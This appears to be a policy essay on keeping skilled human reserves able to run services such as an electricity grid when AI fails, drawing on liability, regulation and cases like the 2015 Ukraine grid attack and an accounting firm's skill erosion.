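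Dutch water boards did not prevent the flood of 1953, when a storm broke through dikes in the south-west and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had warned that many of the dikes were too low, but the country was rebuilding after the war, and the area had many small boards with little money. The Dutch state then paid for much larger defences, and mergers have since reduced more than 2,000 boards to 21. Local independence had kept the boards going for centuries, but it did not guarantee that each could afford adequate dikes.

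Small electorates are also easy to capture. When the boards held separate elections in 2008, about a quarter of voters took part. Turnout rose after the elections moved to the same day as the provincial ones in 2015. Farmers, who often want lower water levels than conservationists do, long held reserved seats, which parliament reduced before the 2023 elections. A separate board for grid experts would probably attract even less interest, since few people would know what the experts do. The most likely candidates would be the experts themselves and the AI's supplier.

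### A legal minimum

None of these arrangements changes the organisation's own reasons for cutting practice. Given a better checker, the managers Gan and Gan describe would still cut it, however secure their income. A legal minimum overrides that choice by requiring, for example, that staff can catch half of all errors unaided.

American reactor operators have had to meet a minimum of this kind for more than three decades. Since 2020, Californian law has required hospitals to keep three months of protective equipment, which moves the cost of that stock from the state budget to the hospitals. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how to maintain that competence while AI does the routine work.

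Firms will be tempted to evade a minimum, increasingly so as AI improves. For the organisation that bears 30% of the harm, meeting the 50% requirement adds 0.030 (in the model's units) to its costs in each period with the weakest checker, 0.117 with the middle one and 0.190 with the best. The gain from cheating is about six times as large with the best checker as with the weakest. Regulators can also weaken the rule by granting exemptions, by counting hours instead of skill, or by not counting at all, as happened with manual flying in the United States. Testing staff on planted errors would be harder to evade, as long as the examiner is independent.

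### Making firms pay when they cannot cope

Liability changes the share of the harm that an organisation bears. If the law raised that share from 30% to 100%, the organisation with the middling checker would catch 50% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 23%. Liability wouldn't help much where the AI is excellent, because the organisation with the best checker already bears all the harm and still keeps little skill.

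Liability could also reveal which firms still have skilled staff. In Bauer's model, a firm with capable people can safely promise large compensation, since its staff will catch most of the AI's failures. A firm without them cannot afford the same promise. The promise that separates a firm from less skilled ones is

$$\Lambda = c_0 + \frac{\chi}{\theta\pi}\,\ln\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of AI failures that the firm's staff can fix, and $\rho_0$ is that share at the least skilled firm that makes a meaningful promise. $\chi$ is what the customer has at stake, $\theta$ the chance of proving the firm at fault, $\pi$ the AI's failure rate, and $c_0$ a fixed cost of going to court. If the AI fails in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the second term grows tenfold. When failures are rare, even a firm with no skilled staff can make a generous promise, because it will rarely have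 to keep it, so only a very large promise distinguishes the firms that could handle a failure.

The law and a firm's finances limit how much it can promise. If customers can prove fault only half the time, a firm has to promise twice the loss to compensate them fully on average, and English and American courts may strike down such a clause as a penalty. Bauer examines ten combinations of occupation and contract setting in these two countries and finds that only British software development and British auditing fully satisfy his condition. In British legal research and radiology, firms would run out of money first. He suggests that firms held back by the courts should instead make fault easier to prove by keeping logs and audit trails, which are also required for an escrow deposit. His calibrations are illustrative, and he runs a firm that advises on compliance.

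Courts have enforced liability for centuries, but nobody seems to have shown that it keeps people competent to work without AI. Firms can weaken it by capping their liability in contracts, pooling it through insurance, or going bankrupt. A legal minimum can force the least skilled firms to promise some compensation, but it also pushes other firms' promises towards the maximum, so the promises no longer distinguish capable firms from one another. Liability suits an accountant or a software firm better than the electricity operator, because a week's blackout costing $10 billion would be more than the operator could pay, and the state would probably step in.

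### Publishing the results

Published audits could help with the problem Healy and Malhotra describe, since voters can't reward the upkeep of a reserve whose condition they never see, but audits alone have a poor record. The American Society of Civil Engineers has graded U.S. infrastructure every few years since 1998, and the overall grade stayed in the D range until 2021. The society's members would also earn money from repairs, which gives politicians an excuse to discount the grades. The outside panels on the nuclear weapons workforce probably had more effect because they reported to the people who controlled the money.

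An audit is stronger if failing it brings an automatic penalty. The electricity operator's regulator could use the levy to pay an independent examiner, publish the cadre's score each year, and tie it to what the AI may do. If the experts failed, then until they passed again the operator would have to keep peak demand within the 8,000 megawatts that the old methods can safely deliver. The managers would then lose money in an ordinary year, instead of only in a rare interruption, so keeping the cadre would make sense on financial grounds alone. The weak point is that the regulator might not enforce the limit in the first cold winter after a failed test, when customers would be paying more, or going short, because of a risk that none of them had ever seen.

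## Would a reserve work when it was called on?

A cadre could pass its test every year and still fail in its first long interruption. The best evidence on how it would perform comes from organisations that lost ordinary automation and had to do the work themselves, sometimes at a few minutes' notice.

### Closing the breakers by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers took over the software that three Ukrainian companies used to control their local electricity networks remotely. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and ruined some of the devices that carried commands to the substations, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the cybersecurity training organisation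 SANS.

Field staff went to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The control systems took much longer to recover, and two months later the companies were still running their networks with constraints. When hackers attacked a Ukrainian transmission substation in December 2016, the utility again switched to manual and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018).

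This was a success, but the task was simpler than the one the hypothetical electricity operator's cadre would face. A local network keeps delivering power without remote control as long as its switches stay in position. The crews had to undo what the attackers had done and then mostly leave the network alone, whereas dispatchers must keep deciding which power stations run. SANS also warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

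### Factories and hospitals on paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, lost most of its computers to ransomware in March 2019. It refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups. Some plants switched to manual operation, and in places retired workers came back to show colleagues how to run the lines the old way. Other lines stopped. The division that presses aluminium into shapes ran at about half its normal output in the first days. After a week most of it had recovered to 70–80%, but its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill. Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner, or about $40 million.

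The retired workers were an accidental reserve. They could help because the machines still had manual controls and had changed little since the workers left. If the attack had come 15 years later, fewer of them would have been fit to return.

Hospitals have had longer interruptions. The University of Vermont's medical centre went without its electronic records for almost a month in autumn 2020. Its doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients, but they could not look up what each patient was being given, and the cancer clinic turned many people away while staff rebuilt treatment plans. In 2021 Ireland's health service took about four months to fully restore its computers, even though the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week.

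Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) estimated that when ransomware attacks hit US hospitals, deaths among older patients already admitted rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few dozen extra deaths, but it suggests that a fallback can keep a service open and still be considerably worse than the service it replaces. These hospitals mainly lacked information, and a cadre without current records would lack it too.

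### The accounting firm that forgot

The case closest to a loss of comprehension did not involve an attack. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm that, among other tasks, calculates how much value its clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. Tax rules and accounting rules allow different amounts, so someone has to track the difference from year to year.

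In 2008 the firm bought software that did all this and produced a finished tax form. Managers saw some danger of losing the skill, so they made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. The firm encouraged the rest to attend courses, but nobody checked what they knew. One accountant recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions because the software already had the rules built in.

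In 2015 the firm replaced its accounting systems with a single general system that lacked this function. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. The remaining accountants went back to spreadsheets, but they did not know everything the old software had done. It had been allocating the differences between the two sets of rules automatically, and after the change nobody did this. In an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), one accountant recalled that the firm had rejected this function for the new system as a luxury.

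The accounts looked normal for months before clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports. Meanwhile, the accountants studied tax law, opened old client files in the retired software to work out how it had reached its figures, and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

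One accountant with long experience had lost skills, while another, who joined at about the time the software arrived, had never learned to do the work by hand. The head of the department still knew the subject well and was surprised that her staff did not.

The evidence comes from interviews at one firm, mostly after the event, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after. The 2018 paper identified only three people who had used both systems. The recovery also had advantages that an AI-run grid would not offer. The supplier was still in business and willing to help. Rinta-Kahila points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the software followed fixed rules and was not AI. The accountants could therefore compare its old reports with published law and infer what it had done.

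| Case | What people had to do | How long it took | Who still knew how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Close breakers at substations | 3 to 6 hours for power, over two months for normal operation | Field staff |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Run production lines without computers | Most of the worst-hit division at 70–80% after a week | Older and retired workers |
| Vermont hospital, 2020 | Treat patients without electronic records | Almost a month | Doctors and nurses, who lacked the records |
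| Accounting firm, 2015 | Relearn a task the software had done | Some months to notice, about two years to improve clearly | The supplier, and one manager |

There is less evidence about interruptions to AI itself. The customer-support agents described earlier coped well when their AI assistant went down, but they had been talking to customers throughout, so they were not taking over a job the AI had been doing alone.

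### A fallback that exists only on paper

Before 2015, a risk register at the accounting firm could have listed spreadsheets, qualified accountants and a trained key user as a sound fallback. Shelby calls a fallback like this fictional. In his framework, people count as a fallback only if the manual route is staffed, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. If any of these conditions is missing, he would class the service as irreducible, meaning that losing the AI would end the service even if a fallback is documented.

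The test is useful because an outsider can apply it. An examiner can ask the electricity operator for the names of the 40 people, the date each last ran the grid unaided, and the result. Shelby has not tried his framework on a real firm, and his examples are stylised, so it is unclear how many fallbacks would pass.

A proposal for chemical plants goes further and would have them show that they can run for 72 hours without AI. The plant's emergency shutdown equipment, which works independently of the AI, would stay on. Examiners would record how many errors the crew made and how long it took to bring the process under stable manual control, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. The AI would then return, at first as an adviser, while people kept running the plant and compared their decisions with its suggestions.

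A three-day test is long enough to exhaust a crew that can work well for only one shift, but too short to show whether a reserve could staff a longer interruption. Eighteen dispatchers, each working one eight-hour shift a day, could fill the electricity operator's six control-room seats for 72 hours, but the operator needs 30 to fill them permanently. A test on a mild spring weekend would also be much easier than one during a cold week in January.

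The accounting firm would probably have passed a 72-hour test. Its staff could produce reports by hand, but the reports were wrong, and nobody outside noticed for months. A test therefore has to check the work against known answers and include tasks that come up only once a year. The operator's dispatchers could show their ability in three days, but its outage planners would have to plan a whole season of repairs. The examiner would then run that plan through a grid simulator.

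### What Congress asked for

US Senator Angus King argued that the attack on Ukraine's grid would have done more damage if the country had not still been able to run the grid manually. Congress passed his Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot at the national laboratories to look for weak points in energy systems and evaluate ways of isolating the most critical systems, including analog and non-digital controls. Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot.

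Participation was voluntary, and the act did not require any utility to install manual controls or keep people who could use them. It also dealt with equipment, but a fallback needs people with the knowledge to use that equipment safely. A hand-operated switch protects a substation from remote attack, but someone still has to know when it is safe to close the switch.

### When people are too slow

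Every case in the table involved work that people had done before machines did it. The Ukrainian breakers had manual controls, and the hospitals had once run on paper. An AI-run system might never have had a manual mode, or might have grown beyond what manual operation could handle.

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 card payments a second for fraud. If a person needs a minute to check one payment, keeping up would take 60,000 people working at once, more than any cadre could supply. The standard reply is that people do not have to match the AI, because they can run a smaller or cruder service. Fixed rules could let ordinary payments through and hold one in every 1,000 for a person to check. That would occupy 60 people at a time, or about 300 employees around the clock. More fraud would get through, but the shops would stay open.

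Grids already divide the work in this way. Simple protective devices, which engineers understand well, disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, much faster than any dispatcher could. Dispatchers without the AI could leave those devices on, plan every half hour instead of every minute, and keep larger safety margins. The reserve then has to include this cruder service as well as the people, and it works only while that service can meet demand.

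The reply fails where a slower service would be useless. The F-16 fighter is unstable by design, and a pilot cannot hold it steady without its flight computers. Its safety depends on backup computers that engineers understand, and practice at flying by hand would not change that. For an AI-run system like this, a cadre could investigate and explain a fault but could not take over. Regulators would have to decide whether they could accept that before such a system was built, since afterwards they would have few options.

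### Who may call the reserve in?

In Ukraine, the power cut made the emergency obvious. There is no such clear signal when an AI's decisions slowly get worse. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, point out that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system. They also recommend that organisations rehearse working without the AI, but they base this on general resilience research and have not tested it.

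Even someone with the authority to call in the reserve may hesitate, because the cost is immediate and easy to see. For the electricity operator, it depends heavily on the weather. If dispatchers working by hand use 2% more fuel than the AI, a mild day under manual control costs about $110,000 extra. On the coldest evening, manual control would mean cutting off 1,200 megawatts of demand. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour of lost supply, four hours of this would cost $48 million. A shift supervisor who called in the reserve unnecessarily might well lose her job, while one who trusted a faulty AI could say she had followed procedure.

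The operator can settle part of this in advance. It could list the events that automatically move the AI to an advisory role, such as lost sensor data, controls that swing back and forth, or a plan that fails in the separate simulator. On mild days, the supervisor on duty could call in the cadre without having to justify it afterwards. On cold days, the decision would go to a named official at the regulator, who would have an hour to answer. Regular takeovers on mild days would also make the step less dramatic.

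Automatic triggers catch only the failures that somebody thought to list. For other failures, the operator depends on an expert who finds the AI's plan odd and on managers who take her seriously. Managers can also act too soon, as they did at the accounting firm, where they withdrew the software without finding out whether the staff could do the work without it. Whoever has the power to switch off an AI therefore also needs the results of the cadre's tests.

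### A reserve as an excuse

A reserve could also do harm by making people more willing to hand work over. Shelby gives the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers, with a staffed contact centre as the fallback. He thinks the main danger is that the firm will be tempted to shrink the centre until it can no longer take the calls, while still listing it as a fallback in its register.

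Something similar happened at the accounting firm, where Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the software's explanation features reassured the accountants because they could look up how it worked whenever they needed to, though they rarely did. The key user similarly reassured managers, who saw no great problem in relying on one person. Both safeguards seem to have made it easier for everyone else to stop learning.

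A reserve's benefit can be cancelled if it makes the regulator less cautious. Suppose a reserve works half the time and so halves the expected damage from an interruption. If the regulator, reassured by the reserve, lets the region's dependence on the AI grow until each interruption would do twice the damage, the expected damage is the same as it was without the reserve, and the region is also paying $16.8 million a year for the cadre.

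One reply is that delegation will grow anyway, because firms and governments are under strong pressure to use whatever works best. If so, the reserve doesn't cause the growth and still reduces the damage. This argument is persuasive for a software firm, whose competitors will automate whether or not it keeps a reserve. It is weaker for a power grid or a tax office, where a regulator or minister can block automation but may approve it because of a reserve that exists only on paper.

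This danger would be smaller if the AI's permissions depended on the cadre's latest test result, as suggested earlier, because a reserve that existed only on paper would no longer justify any permissions. Any request to delegate more to the AI would have to start with a harder test, paid for by the operator.
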